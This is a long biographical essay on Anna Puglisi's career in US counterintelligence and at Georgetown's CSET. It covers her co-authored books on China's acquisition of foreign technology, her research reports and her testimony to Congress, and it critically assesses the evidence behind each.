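# Anna Puglisi: her career from US counterintelligence to technology policy research

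## Education and government career, to 2020

Anna Puglisi is an American analyst who studies how China develops science and technology and acquires them from abroad. She spent about twenty years in the US government, later serving as National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia, and then moved to Georgetown University, where she could publish. During her career, US policy changed as officials who had worried mainly about government secrets came to treat university laboratories, commercial know-how and genetic data as targets of foreign intelligence services. Puglisi worked on that problem first in posts that left almost no public record, and later in publications and before Congress.

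Most public information about Puglisi's education and government career comes from short biographies that her later employers published and from a few remarks of her own. The biographies agree, but they share whole sentences, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

Counterintelligence, a recurring term in Puglisi's work, is the effort to detect and block foreign states that try to obtain a country's secrets, technology or influence. The Congressional Research Service report *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)* (2018) uses the broader definition in Executive Order 12333. That definition covers sabotage, assassination and terrorism as well as spying, and it includes deceiving and exploiting foreign intelligence services, not only guarding against them.

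Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge from one country or organisation to another. Most of it is ordinary, as when a company licenses a patent or a student takes a doctorate home, but some of it is theft. Other cases fall between the two and are harder to judge. Mirriam-Grace MacIntyre (2024), in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery*, described one from her time as executive director of the government's counterintelligence centre. A graduate student overseas asked an adjunct professor at an American university to collaborate on quantum theory, a request that breaks no law on its face. The student turned out to have money from an adversary government and a place at a university with military ties, and the proposed topic matched one of that military's top collection priorities.

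Research security means protecting research from theft, hidden conflicts of interest and misuse by foreign states. Much of it consists of scientists disclosing foreign funding and outside appointments, and universities vetting their partners.

In August 2021, Puglisi appeared at a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, later published as *Beijing's Long Arm* (2023). If the United States looked only at intelligence officers, direct military applications and illegal acts, she told the senators, "I believe we will fail." She explained that many of the dealings that matter begin as legitimate collaborations or business deals and later move into a grey area.

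### Indiana, Beijing and Nankai

According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, Puglisi holds a BA in biology with honours, an MS in environmental science and a master's in public administration, all from Indiana University. She learned Chinese at the Princeton in Beijing language school, and the Hoover Institution, a later employer, describes her as proficient in Mandarin. She was also a visiting scholar in the economics department of Nankai University in Tianjin, where she mainly studied science policy, including how China planned its science and technology, built the infrastructure for them and was reforming its universities.

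The biographies give no years for any of this, but Puglisi recalled studying in China in the late 1990s in an interview for *China Tech PR War* (2021), an episode of the National Intelligence University's podcast, Intelligence Jumpstart. She did not name the university, though Nankai is the only Chinese one in her biographies.

She remembered the returnees, Chinese scientists who had trained abroad and come home. In her time each science department had one or two, which she thought was enough to change a laboratory but not the culture of a department. Ten years later, by her account, the same university had more than 200 returnees on its faculty, 20 new deans and a returnee as president. She attributed this to decades of state investment, first in buildings and equipment, then in programmes to bring people back, at universities that the Cultural Revolution had all but shut. These are one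 person's recollections of one campus, and she gave no source for the figures, although she added that other leading Chinese universities had changed in the same way. They explain a good deal about her later work, which is often about the movement of people and skills and comparatively little about stolen documents.

### Analyst of foreign science

An analyst of foreign science judges how good another country is at a given field, where its abilities come from, and what that means for the analyst's own country. Puglisi's CSET biography describes her work in similar terms: she developed "multidisciplinary efforts to understand global technology developments", their effect on American competitiveness and security, and foreign attempts to target US technology. In her *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* (2024), she wrote that she had spent most of her career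 on China's scientific development and its strategy for acquiring technology.

On the podcast, she argued that American officials and executives tended to assume that China could not innovate, or that it ran five to ten years behind. That assumption creates risk, because people who believe it will accept a joint venture or laboratory partnership they would otherwise refuse. She thought the problem was partly linguistic. When Chinese planners write about innovation, they mean three things: work at the world frontier, technology that is new to China, and foreign technology that is new to China and modified there. An analyst who considers only the first meaning will dismiss a transfer of older equipment as harmless, even though it may be the step the recipient was missing. For this reason, she insisted on reading the documents in Chinese. She called China's system "very stratified" and did not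 claim that the country was strong everywhere.

Puglisi has said more than once that people kept asking her, during her government years, for "the list" of technologies that China was trying to get. At the Senate hearing she said that such a list existed only in a very general sense. The specialists working on a project in China looked for what it lacked themselves, and they knew which equipment or foreign laboratory would fill the gap. American counterintelligence calls such people nontraditional collectors, meaning scientists, students and businesspeople who gather technology but are not intelligence officers. If she was right, a fixed list of protected items will always miss much of what is sought, and officials need people who understand the science well enough to guess what will be sought next.

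It is unclear who she was working for at the time. The printed transcript has a dash where she would have named her former employer, moments after an audio fault interrupted her. Her biographies place her in the Senior Analytic Service but do not define it or name the agency it belonged to. The title implies a senior rank for analysts, but nothing more can safely be inferred from it. According to the podcast's guest note, she spent twenty years in the US government, which would mean she started around 2000, but her employers' biographies do not date any post she held before Georgetown. The studies she wrote in those years are also mostly unavailable. Apart from *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, the 2013 book she co-wrote, her biographies refer only to "countless related proprietary studies".

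According to CSET, Puglisi also started a government-wide working group on developments in the biological sciences and worked on several biosecurity issues. The group's name, members, dates and findings are not public, so its importance is impossible to judge. Still, the group is the clearest sign that her interest in biotechnology, the subject of most of her later research, began in government. She also received the FBI Director's Award for Excellence. Her biographies give neither the year nor the reason, and the award does not show that she worked for the FBI.

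### The East Asia post

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) leads counterintelligence across the US government. It sits under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and took its present form in 2014, when the government merged several older offices. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the center writes the national counterintelligence strategy, ranks the threats, coordinates budgets and assesses the damage after a spy case or a leak. It also warns companies and universities about foreign intelligence threats. It may not conduct investigations or operations of its own.

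That restriction affected what Puglisi could do there. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Organizational Assessment* (2022), the fullest public study of the centre, found that it had an unclear mission, a small budget and little leverage over the agencies it was supposed to lead. It could advise departments outside the intelligence community, such as those that fund science, but it could not pay for their security programmes or require them to have any. Officials at the centre told committee staff that much of their influence came from personal relationships and advocacy.

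The same study describes a disagreement about the centre's purpose. Some officials thought counterintelligence was mainly a job for the intelligence agencies. Others wanted a national effort that included laboratories, companies and universities, because foreign services now sought so much of their material there. Puglisi belongs with the second group. On the podcast she complained that American counterintelligence was still designed to counter the Soviet Union and focused on intelligence officers and military end uses.

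No official description of the East Asia post seems to be public. The best guide is the career of Mirriam-Grace MacIntyre, who held the parallel post for Russia, Europe and Eurasia from 2016. According to her biography from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, she led the development of counterintelligence strategies, plans and initiatives, and her office pushed through security improvements at NATO. (The biography does not separate this post from her next, more senior one, so some of these duties may belong to the later job.) Puglisi's job looks similar. Her office had few powers to compel anyone, so it relied mainly on advice. She advised senior American and foreign officials, academics and companies on counterintelligence, including research security, according to the Hoover Institution. She also designed "mitigation strategies", as her biographies call them, to help public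 bodies and private firms protect their technology.

### The 2020 strategy

Her biographers connect her with only one public document from these years, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *National Counterintelligence Strategy of the United States of America 2020-2022* (2020). A 2002 law requires such a strategy. The centre's director, William Evanina, approved this one in August 2019, President Trump signed it on 7 January 2020, and the centre released it on 10 February.

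Earlier strategies had sorted the threat by country. Evanina called the new one a "paradigm shift", as Intelligence Community News reported in *NCSC unveils National Counterintelligence Strategy*, because it started from the things under attack. It has five objectives, in no fixed order of priority:

- protect critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid and the financial system;
- reduce threats to key supply chains;
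- counter the exploitation of the US economy;
- defend American democracy against foreign influence;
- counter foreign cyber and technical intelligence operations.

The third objective is the closest to Puglisi's field. It asserts that foreign intelligence entities have embedded themselves in national laboratories, universities and industry, mostly through commercial or academic routes, including front companies, joint ventures, mergers, direct investment and talent recruitment programmes. It puts the cost to the United States at hundreds of billions of dollars, without giving a source. The remedies are modest by comparison. The government undertakes to improve its detection of threats to research and industry, share warnings with universities and companies, and track foreign investment more closely, but sets no budgets or deadlines. Most of the work depends on universities and firms choosing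 to cooperate, a weakness that Senate staff described two years later.

Puglisi's CSET biography credits her with "a prominent role" in drafting the strategy, and the host of *Intelligence Jumpstart* repeated the phrase in 2021. The document names no drafters. According to the Senate committee, one of the centre's directorates was responsible for producing it in consultation with departments across the government, so many people must have contributed to the text. Later biographies are vaguer about her role. The Hoover Institution's says she helped draft "national science and technology strategies", which is a different claim. Neither the USCC's *Anna B. Puglisi*, written for a congressional commission on China in 2023, nor the more recent *Anna Puglisi* from the Bush School of Government & Public Service mentions the drafting. None of this contradicts the CSET claim. As a regional officer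 for East Asia, she would have been an obvious person to consult on a strategy so concerned with China, and its economic objective resembles her later testimony. But the claim rests on an employer's biography, and nobody outside the government can say which passages she wrote.

Puglisi's dates in the post are also uncertain. The dates in circulation, 2019 to 2020, are plausible, but none of her employers' biographies confirms them. Drafting of the strategy was under way by the summer of 2019, and CSET's biography calls it "recently released", so the biography probably dates from 2020 or soon after. By May 2021 she had co-written a CSET paper on the technologies that China wanted from abroad.

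## The books with William Hannas and James Mulvenon

Puglisi was still a government analyst in 2013, when Routledge published *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, which she wrote with William Hannas and James Mulvenon. The three argue that China has built a state-backed system for acquiring foreign technology, and that most of it operates openly. Her later research and testimony start from the same idea.

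### The co-authors

Hannas, the lead author, is a linguist with a doctorate in Asian languages. According to CSET's *William Hannas*, he began his career on submarines and as an analyst of foreign ciphers, later taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the CIA, and rose to the agency's Senior Intelligence Service. The 2013 book identified his and Puglisi's employer only as "a component of the US federal government". He had already written two books on Asian writing systems, and in one he argued that those systems curb creativity. He joined CSET in 2019, shortly before Puglisi, and is now its lead analyst, writing mostly about Chinese artificial intelligence.

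Mulvenon came from the private sector. He trained as a Chinese linguist, wrote a doctoral thesis on the Chinese military's business empire, and by 2013 was a vice-president at Defense Group, Inc. He specialized in Chinese hacking and the Chinese military. By January 2022 he was at SOS International, which does analysis for government and corporate clients, according to USCC's *James Mulvenon* (2022). The Hertog Foundation's undated biography, *James Mulvenon*, places him at Peraton Labs after that. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *James Mulvenon*, apparently from 2025, lists him as chief intelligence officer of Pamir Consulting.

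Puglisi brought degrees in science and her study of Chinese research policy at Nankai, but her share of the work is harder to identify because the contents list on the publisher's page for *Chinese Industrial Espionage* credits no chapter to a single author. The three also wrote in their introduction that they claimed no expertise in counterintelligence, which is odd in hindsight because Puglisi later held one of the government's senior counterintelligence posts.

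### A system mostly in the open

In *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi (2013) seek to explain how China went from the turmoil of 1970 to economic power in four decades. They credit the Chinese people's ability to produce, but argue that the change would have been impossible without cheap, unrestricted access to other countries' technology. Nineteenth-century reformers had already hoped to import what was useful while keeping China's essence. They write that the People's Republic built an apparatus to pursue that aim, which finds foreign technology, acquires it and converts it into weapons and commercial goods without compensating the owners.

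They write that very little of this is secret, because the projects appear in policy documents and the press. They call traditional espionage "relatively minor". They conclude that government action will achieve little unless the owners of technology also protect it.

Reading foreign technical literature is among the oldest parts of the system. *China's Use of Open Sources*, the book's second chapter, dates the national network to a State Council plan of 1956. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC) followed two years later. It collects foreign journals, reports and conference papers and passes them to Chinese researchers. By 1985 the country had 412 major institutes of this kind, with more than 25,000 staff. Automation later reduced the numbers to 353 institutes and 15,782 people in 2005. Other libraries handle patents, technical standards and military subjects.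 Clients can order research on a particular problem and tell collectors whether the material helped. According to the chapter, this close work with users, under government intelligence specialists, separates the network from an ordinary library system.

Much of the rest of the system centres on people and their skills. Arturo Munoz summarised these channels, using the book's figures, in a December 2015 review for the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Transfer centres in China connect companies, universities and research institutes. About 440,000 foreign experts work in the country each year, half of them from the West and Japan. In the United States, a Washington group looked for new American technology, found Chinese customers for it and worked out how to pass it on cheaply. An exchange centre in McLean, Virginia, kept a database of US-based Chinese scholars to match their skills with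 the needs of industries in China. Scholars could take part without moving back, by lecturing, consulting, holding a part-time post or starting a company. For those who did return, the state ran subsidised parks where they could turn what they had learned abroad into products.

The parts could support one another. In the 1980s, for example, a military information centre kept a database of foreign specialists that recorded their addresses, their achievements and whether they had visited China, so a search for a document could also lead to one of these specialists.

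Two chapters cover plainly secret methods, human spying and hacking. Puglisi and her co-authors reject the popular "thousand grains of sand" theory of human spying, which holds that China collects small pieces of information through large numbers of amateurs and prefers ethnic Chinese agents. They argue that Chinese case officers work much like those of other countries, pay for information, and want more non-Chinese agents than they have managed to recruit. The authors consider hacking far more serious, calling it "perhaps the most devastating form of Chinese espionage", so their phrase "relatively minor" refers only to traditional espionage.

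The introduction also claims that the acquisition system dwarfs China's own legitimate scientific enterprise, but the figures in the second chapter do not support this. According to that chapter, China had only 5.62 technical information workers for every 100 research and development staff in 2005, up from 3.14 in 1997, though this count leaves out the transfer groups and the hackers.

### The maglev train

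The same chapter describes a design bureau in Beijing that was working on a magnetic levitation train. Over three years ISTIC supplied the bureau with documents in English, French, Japanese, German and Russian, and the engineers found answers in them to many of their main problems. Foreign sources reportedly cut the researchers' costs by 40 to 50 per cent and their time by 60 to 70 per cent.

The figures come from a celebratory article that He Defang, then ISTIC's director, wrote for a Chinese trade journal. He was describing the value of his own institute's services. The chapter does not explain how he measured the savings, and it includes no estimate from the design bureau. The example does show that the head of ISTIC considered it the institute's job to shorten Chinese research by supplying foreign results, and that he was willing to say so in print.

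It involves no theft, however. Published papers are meant to be read, and engineers everywhere read the foreign literature before they build something. The authors concede that learning from others' work is hardly unique to China, and base their case on the scale of the effort and on how much of Chinese research begins this way.

### What public documents can prove

Hannas and his co-authors relied on public Chinese-language sources and deliberately avoided privileged access. Other readers of Chinese can therefore check their work, which is an advantage over most writing on intelligence.

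Their best evidence of how Chinese intelligence collectors thought is *Sources and Methods of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence*, a 1991 book that Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao based on a graduate course they had prepared at a Chinese military information centre. Huo and Wang describe, with some relish, how American reviewers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory went through 388,000 classified documents in 33 days, about two a minute for each reviewer, and released some 19,400 by mistake, including at least eight highly secret items on thermonuclear weapons. Huo and Wang concluded that collectors should watch such places regularly so that they wouldn't have to rely on luck.

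Huo and Wang's account is weaker evidence of how much the intelligence network mattered. They complained that many important people in China regarded intelligence work as supplementary. In their 2013 book, Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi infer that some Chinese scientists preferred to do their own research. The complaint could equally mean that the network was less central than its staff wanted it to be.

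The Chinese word *qingbao* is also hard to translate because it covers both "information" and "intelligence", and an institute of technical information sounds much more innocent than one of technical intelligence. In 1992 the Chinese government replaced *qingbao* with a more neutral word in the names of ISTIC and similar bodies. An ISTIC official later explained that the old name had aroused suspicion, especially among Chinese overseas. The authors discuss this openly and say they tried not to steer readers by their choice of word, but in the same chapter they endorse the description of open-source collection as "an element of PRC espionage".

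A policy document is good evidence of what officials wanted, and a staff count shows that an office exists, but neither can show that a particular technology was transferred, that anyone broke the law in transferring it, or that Chinese industry benefited. This problem is greatest with the professional associations, whose members may join for their own reasons. A later study, CSET's *Overseas Professionals and Technology Transfer to China*, warns that such groups may serve the Chinese state or may simply share knowledge as scientists do, and that members do not necessarily hold the values a group advertises.

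### Praise and objections

Munoz called the book the most thorough and insightful review to date of how China acquires foreign technology. One of his two complaints was that the authors, eager to discredit myths about Chinese spying, played down a real difference: China supplements standard methods by co-opting some of the students, tourists and business travellers who go abroad. He relied on *Tiger Trap*, a 2011 book by the journalist David Wise that cites senior FBI counterintelligence officers.

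He also complained that the title is misleading, because much of the book deals with overt mechanisms rather than espionage. The book does put spying and hacking in separate chapters, and it acknowledges a "thin line" between stealing secrets and informal transfer. But the complaint matters because the book accuses the whole system of taking technology without compensating the owners, and that charge fits some parts much better than others. It fits the hacking of trade secrets, where a company loses something it owned. It doesn't fit the reading of journal articles, for which nobody owes the scientists who wrote them money, or of patents, which governments publish so that others can learn from them.

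The publisher's page quotes two other reviews, though publishers choose flattering extracts. The *New York Times* review called the book "likely to annoy and please in equal measure" and stressed that the system it describes depends more on people than on hacking. *Foreign Affairs* reported that the authors believed the scale of technology theft was unprecedented. The word "theft" tends to support Munoz's point about the title.

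### Beyond Espionage

The authors do not seem to have answered Munoz directly, but the next book addressed part of his objection. *China's Quest for Foreign Technology: Beyond Espionage* appeared in September 2020 with a 2021 copyright date. Hannas edited it with Didi Kirsten Tatlow, a former *New York Times* journalist in Beijing who had moved to the German Council on Foreign Relations. It had seventeen contributors, one of them anonymous. The contents page lists Puglisi as the sole author of chapter 5, "The myth of the stateless global society", and chapter 16, "Chinese students, scholarship, and US innovation" (Hannas and Tatlow 2021). She wrote chapter 12, on the impact of China's policies, with Tatlow and Greg Walton, an IT specialist.

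In the opening chapter of *China's Quest for Foreign Technology*, Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, a CSET analyst, divide technology transfers into legal, illegal and "extralegal". They class university enrolments, conferences and direct purchases as legal, and breach of contract, hacking and spying as illegal. They also list reverse engineering as illegal, although American trade secret law generally allows it. The extralegal group includes talent programmes, returnee parks and professional associations, whose dealings usually escape outside scrutiny, so nobody can know whether they are lawful. This scheme is clearer than the 2013 book's, but it makes one of the editors' larger claims hard to test, that such informal practices account for many, perhaps most, of China's acquisitions.

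Hannas and Chang also updated the count of state-run parks and transfer centres. It was fewer than 300 in the 2013 book, 900 in an unpublished 2017 paper, and around 2,000 by mid-2019. The number of overseas professional associations rose from about 60 to 200 over the same period. Hannas and Chang admit that better searching might explain some of the increase, but they think the growth was real because new state programmes appeared in the same years. That is plausible, though the counts are weak evidence of how much technology passed through these organisations.

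They were more willing than before to credit China with success. In 2013 the authors had written of "the paramount role of mimicry" in Chinese science. Hannas and Chang now wanted to "temper" earlier disparaging statements, because China had nearly reached parity in the technology it needed while keeping its political system. The book also covered more of the world, with chapters on Europe, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Its politics were more explicit, and the preface calls China a "neo-totalitarian technological power". Some contributors had left government and could speak more freely.

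Andrew Nathan, in *Foreign Affairs*, called the volume "deeply researched and sophisticated". D. Mitch, in the library journal *Choice*, recommended it but found that the chapters resembled intelligence briefs, full of acronyms and often with little analysis.

In chapter 5, Puglisi disputes four Western assumptions: that innovation requires democracy, that success requires a market economy, that companies no longer have a nationality, and that the United States will always out-innovate its rivals. She argues that Chinese leaders treat technology as a contest between states, and quotes Xi Jinping calling science and technology "a national weapon" in 2016. She accepts that every country may pursue technology to become richer and stronger, but objects that China does so inside a trading and research order that presumes openness and reciprocity.

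Puglisi's best evidence concerns ownership. In 2015 the Communist Party called for "mixed ownership" of state companies, which many foreign observers took for partial privatisation. Puglisi points out that the policy also let state companies buy into private ones, extending the state's reach, and she implies that most of the investment has gone in that direction. She thinks Americans lose the argument with China when they complain about individual cases of bad behaviour, which sound anecdotal, without mentioning these differences between the two systems.

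The chapter is less convincing when she contrasts this with the United States and Europe, whose policies, she writes, do not describe science as a contest. On the Intelligence Jumpstart podcast in 2021, her interviewer, Manolis Priniotakis, asked whether Xi was wrong to see technology competition as zero-sum. He noted that the US National Security Act of 1947 had set up a board to develop technology for national security. Puglisi did not dispute the parallel. She replied that whether Xi's view was right mattered less than how an open democracy should deal with a system that held it.

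## Research and testimony at Georgetown, 2020 to 2024

Puglisi next worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which opened at Georgetown University in 2019 to study how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence, affect national security. Its researchers work largely from public data and Chinese-language documents, as Puglisi had long done.

Puglisi probably joined CSET around March 2020, the date given for her staff profile in *China's quest for human genetic data* (2023), a CSET notice about press coverage. She was a senior fellow, and an archived CSET staff page from January 2022 also lists her as director of biotechnology programs. According to her 2023 USCC biography, her programme treated biotechnology as a national security issue. It used data to map research in key areas and the supply chains behind it, and looked for "ethical asymmetries", presumably differences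 in what countries allow their scientists to do.

### The wish list

After years of being asked for "the list" of technologies China wanted, Puglisi helped publish something close to one. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) examines a monthly bulletin in which China's science ministry advertises foreign technology to Chinese companies.

The ministry has more than 140 "science and technology diplomats" at embassies and consulates in 52 countries. Chinese companies and institutes fill in forms describing what they lack, and the ministry passes the requests to the diplomats. The diplomats look for a foreign partner, often with help from overseas Chinese professional associations, and recommend an investment, a licence or a joint venture. They also hold matchmaking events, which in Houston drew about 300 American businesses a year from 2017 to 2019.

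Fedasiuk and his co-authors read all 642 notices from 2015 to 2020, which named 335 companies, universities, institutes and individuals in 37 countries. They sorted the notices by hand into the ten industries of Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, and separately searched for words related to AI, which appeared in 171 notices, or 27 per cent. Drugs and medical devices were the largest industry. The paper counts 190 projects in that group and puts its share at 25 per cent, but 190 out of 642 is nearly 30 per cent, so one of the figures must be wrong.

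Russia supplied 112 projects, the United States 77, Britain 62 and Japan 57. The Houston consulate found 89 per cent of the American ones, and after the US government closed it in July 2020, the bulletin listed only one more. The paper concluded that the United States needed to work with its allies, which together hosted far more of the targeted projects than it did.

The researchers picked 30 companies at random from the 2015 and 2016 notices to see whether the diplomats had succeeded. Fourteen had formed a Chinese partnership or "otherwise exposed their IP", eight had not, and there was too little evidence to tell for the other eight. Some of the fourteen are convincing examples of success. Drylet, an American wastewater company, signed an agreement with a Nanjing utility fourteen months after diplomats in Houston recommended it in September 2016.

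Other cases are much weaker. The evidence against a South Korean electronics firm is that it attended a conference in Chengdu. A British sensor company is listed because one of its software developers took an e-commerce job in Shenzhen. A Chinese buyer acquired Goodtech, a Norwegian firm, five days before the diplomats filed their report. The authors acknowledge the reversed dates, but elsewhere they write that Chinese firms "had successfully acquired technologies in 14 cases", which is more than these examples support. They also had no comparison group, and many technology companies that no diplomat mentioned do business in China.

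The bulletin is better evidence of what Chinese organisations wanted than of what they could do, as its authors acknowledge. The Financial Times called the study "groundbreaking", according to CSET's *Myanmar bars Facebook, Twitter in censorship regime*, and CSET issued Russian and Hungarian translations.

### Huawei and the state laboratories

The bulletin showed how the Chinese state helps companies find technology. Two months later, in *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez et al., 2021), Puglisi and three junior co-authors examined what the state does for a company once it has found the technology. They tried to explain why China had a company able to supply a complete 5G mobile network and the United States did not. They worked from company reports, official inquiries and other researchers' studies, and collected little data of their own.

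Their account of the American decline begins with AT&T. Its guaranteed income as the telephone monopoly had paid for Bell Labs, where researchers could spend years on a problem. After the government broke up the monopoly, the laboratory shrank. American firms came to plan research over three to five years, while a new generation of mobile equipment takes about a decade. Profit margins were small, and no one in Washington acted as the industry disappeared.

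Huawei had a protected home market that accounted for about 40 per cent of the world's 4G equipment. Citing a study from the Center for American Progress, the authors report 99 state-backed loans, worth about $14.8 billion, to customers buying Huawei equipment. Huawei also received about $1.2 billion in direct research subsidies over five years. It typically charged at least 30 per cent less than its competitors. The authors also discuss intellectual property theft, including Huawei's admission in 2003 that an employee had copied part of Cisco's router software, but they attribute most of the company's accelerated growth to industrial policy and state procurement.

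They feared that AI, biotechnology and clean energy could go the same way. In their view, tariffs and export controls would come too late because a young technology often has no product to tax or block. They preferred tools the US government had used before, such as research funding, tax credits, government purchasing and export loans.

One success is weak evidence of how often such support works. At the Senate Intelligence Committee hearing that August, Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said China had spent well over $100 billion trying to match Taiwan's chipmaking and had failed. The paper has held up well on Huawei itself. According to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, the company had 34 per cent of the world telecom equipment market in 2024, two percentage points more than in 2018, despite years of American restrictions. ITIF argues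 that export controls made Huawei a stronger competitor and cost American firms $33 billion in sales to it between 2021 and 2024.

The third study, *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), examined research inside China. Puglisi was its fourth author. State Key Laboratories are elite laboratories, usually within a university or company, that receive money and direction from the central government. The study identified 469 of them. Government bodies ran 285 and enterprises ran 184. Biology was the largest field. The system dates from 1984, and the World Bank put $86 million into the first 81 laboratories.

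The 92 government laboratories with available staff numbers averaged 66 full-time employees. Fifty-nine laboratories reported how many of their staff had awards from two state talent programmes, which recruit leading scientists at home and abroad, and about one in ten of those staff had one. Laboratories that advertise such awards may well have more of them, so the share across the whole system could be lower.

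Chinese media had reported 515 State Key Laboratories in 2019 and a target of 700 for 2020. Weinstein and her co-authors found no evidence that China had reached that target. They acknowledge that their list is incomplete, so it does not establish the total number of laboratories. The finding is still a useful corrective to work that relies on Chinese plans, including some of Puglisi's.

### Biotechnology

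Puglisi's biotechnology programme also worked on American preparedness, which had less to do with China. CSET lists reports on vaccine manufacturing, where the United States relied too much on foreign producers, and on Biosafety Level 3 laboratories, high-containment facilities where scientists study dangerous pathogens. Another report covered gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and loss-of-function research, which removes or weakens them. It credited both with advances in vaccines and gene therapy but warned that some of the work involves highly virulent pathogens. In an April 2023 report, Puglisi, Caroline Schuerger and three others assessed how ready the country was for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic.

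### Before Congress

In August 2021 Puglisi appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee alongside Pottinger and William Evanina, her former director. In her prepared statement, *Testimony before the SSCI* (2021), she argued that American export and visa controls target military users and make exceptions for civilian ones, while Chinese leaders regard every civilian use as a potential military use.

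She gave examples of the damage. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, supplied control software to the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel. In 2011 one of its employees accepted $15,000 to hand over the software, and Sinovel ended the partnership. The American company's shares fell 40 per cent in a day, and 500 of its 700 employees lost their jobs over the next two years. At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, scientists reviewing confidential grant proposals sent them to colleagues in China, who she said used them to set up "shadow labs".

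These are strong examples of harm, but they don't support her argument well. The turbine case was outright theft, and leaking the proposals broke a rule that every reviewer knows. Neither example shows how much the United States loses through the legal and partly legal dealings that worried her most.

She grouped her remedies under five headings:

- invest at home, including money for students who cannot afford to take unpaid laboratory work;
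- accept that China runs a different system and that engagement has not changed it;
- make universities, laboratories and local governments report foreign money, and set clear rules on joining Chinese talent programmes;
- give China access to American institutions and large facilities only if it shares scientific data in return;
- build closer research ties with allies, especially the European Union and Japan.

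Puglisi gave some of her most specific testimony in answer to questions, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-315*. She described a Chinese policy called "serve in place", which she traced to the early 1990s. It seeks help from people who live abroad and have no plans to return, and increasingly for practical know-how, such as how to control quality or move an invention out of the laboratory. When Marco Rubio asked why China wanted Americans' DNA data, she answered that large genetic collections help researchers work out what genes do, an advantage in developing new medicines. That concern later led her to examine the genomics company BGI.

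In February 2023 Puglisi testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, at a hearing on how China educates and trains its future workforce. She sees domestic training as only part of China's talent policy. In other testimony, she cites a 2016 plan to bring in another 1,000 foreign experts, with an emphasis on "famous overseas companies", and a programme through which China has asked scientists abroad for help since 2004.

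That September, the Senate Energy Committee held a hearing on AI and the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories. Puglisi, who said little about AI, explained in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources* (2023) that the laboratories attract Chinese collectors because their work ranges from basic science to usable technology and reveals the government's priorities.

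She paid particular attention to Chinese law. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and Puglisi concluded that a visiting scientist must hand over data if asked, whatever restrictions the host laboratory has placed on it. The law's wording is broad enough to allow such a demand. She cited no case in which the authorities had used the law on a visiting scientist, so it is unclear from her statement how often this happens.

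In her statement, Puglisi put China's science and technology intelligence workforce at 100,000, up from 60,000 in 1985. The 2013 book she co-wrote gave much lower numbers and showed a decline after 1985. The newer numbers may include people outside the main institutes, but she did not explain the difference, and a reader who saw only one set of figures would misunderstand the trend.

She proposed the same five remedies as in 2021, adapted to the laboratories. She called the department's recent security measures a good first step. But she had grown more doubtful of detailed rules meant to separate safe "civilian and private" partners from dangerous ones, and she wanted research security built into programmes from the start.

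### The AI Insight Forum

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings on AI to prepare for legislation. The last two took place on 6 December, according to Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023). Puglisi attended the one on national security. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists her with a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, Alex Karp, who heads the data company Palantir, and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on civil liberties.

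In *Written Statement for Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Puglisi treats AI as one of several technologies, along with biotechnology and green energy, on which future industries will depend. China has made all of them state priorities. She quotes Xi Jinping's October 2018 remark that China must keep AI "securely kept in our own hands", although her footnote cites a government document from 2016. She also points to a 2017 plan to combine military and civilian work in fields such as quantum computing and brain-inspired research, and a separate national programme for "next-generation" AI. She notes that foreign experts are expected to contribute to these programmes.

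The AI risks in the statement therefore come from competition between states. China may obtain American AI research through collaboration and recruitment, and will use what it learns for its military. It may also build a company that dominates the industry. Puglisi names Huawei, BGI and the battery maker CATL as examples of how China first secures its own market for a favoured firm and then expands abroad. She does not discuss loss of control over AI, a risk closer to the subject of that day's other forum. Participants in that forum included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

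To improve research security, she asks for fuller reporting of Chinese government funding, talent awards and dual appointments. She says access to American facilities and data should depend on China keeping to its science agreements. She also wants long-term public investment, noting that the lithium-ion battery took 30 years to get from discovery to development. She tells the senators to watch how fast China is improving in a field rather than where it stands today.

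Much of this statement on AI comes from her September testimony, and almost all of it would apply equally well to batteries, which is a weakness. Reporting rules for universities and research institutes do little to protect the most advanced AI systems, which by 2023 came mainly from private companies. Puglisi does not discuss how those companies should guard their trained models. Her approach better suits the earlier stages of development, when ideas and students still move through universities. Her publication list also includes CSET's work on China's plans to use AI in biotechnology, which is closer to her expertise.

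### Openness and suspicion

Critics of research security have long argued that it damages open science and encourages suspicion of people of Chinese descent. Their best-known target was the Justice Department's China Initiative. It was aimed at economic espionage but also led to prosecutions of academics, several of which failed. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official responsible, said he had seen no bias in its decisions, but that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a harmful perception.

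Senator Roy Blunt raised a milder version of the objection with Puglisi in 2021. He said that time spent in the United States makes friends for the country, and asked about the danger of turning away bright young Chinese. She replied that officials should distinguish undergraduates from graduate students and pay attention to those in sensitive fields. She then turned to the pressure Beijing can put on students whose families are still in China. Blunt was not satisfied, and answered that those students could not understand America in the same way without coming. He added that undergraduates who did no research were different from people sending results to a copied laboratory.

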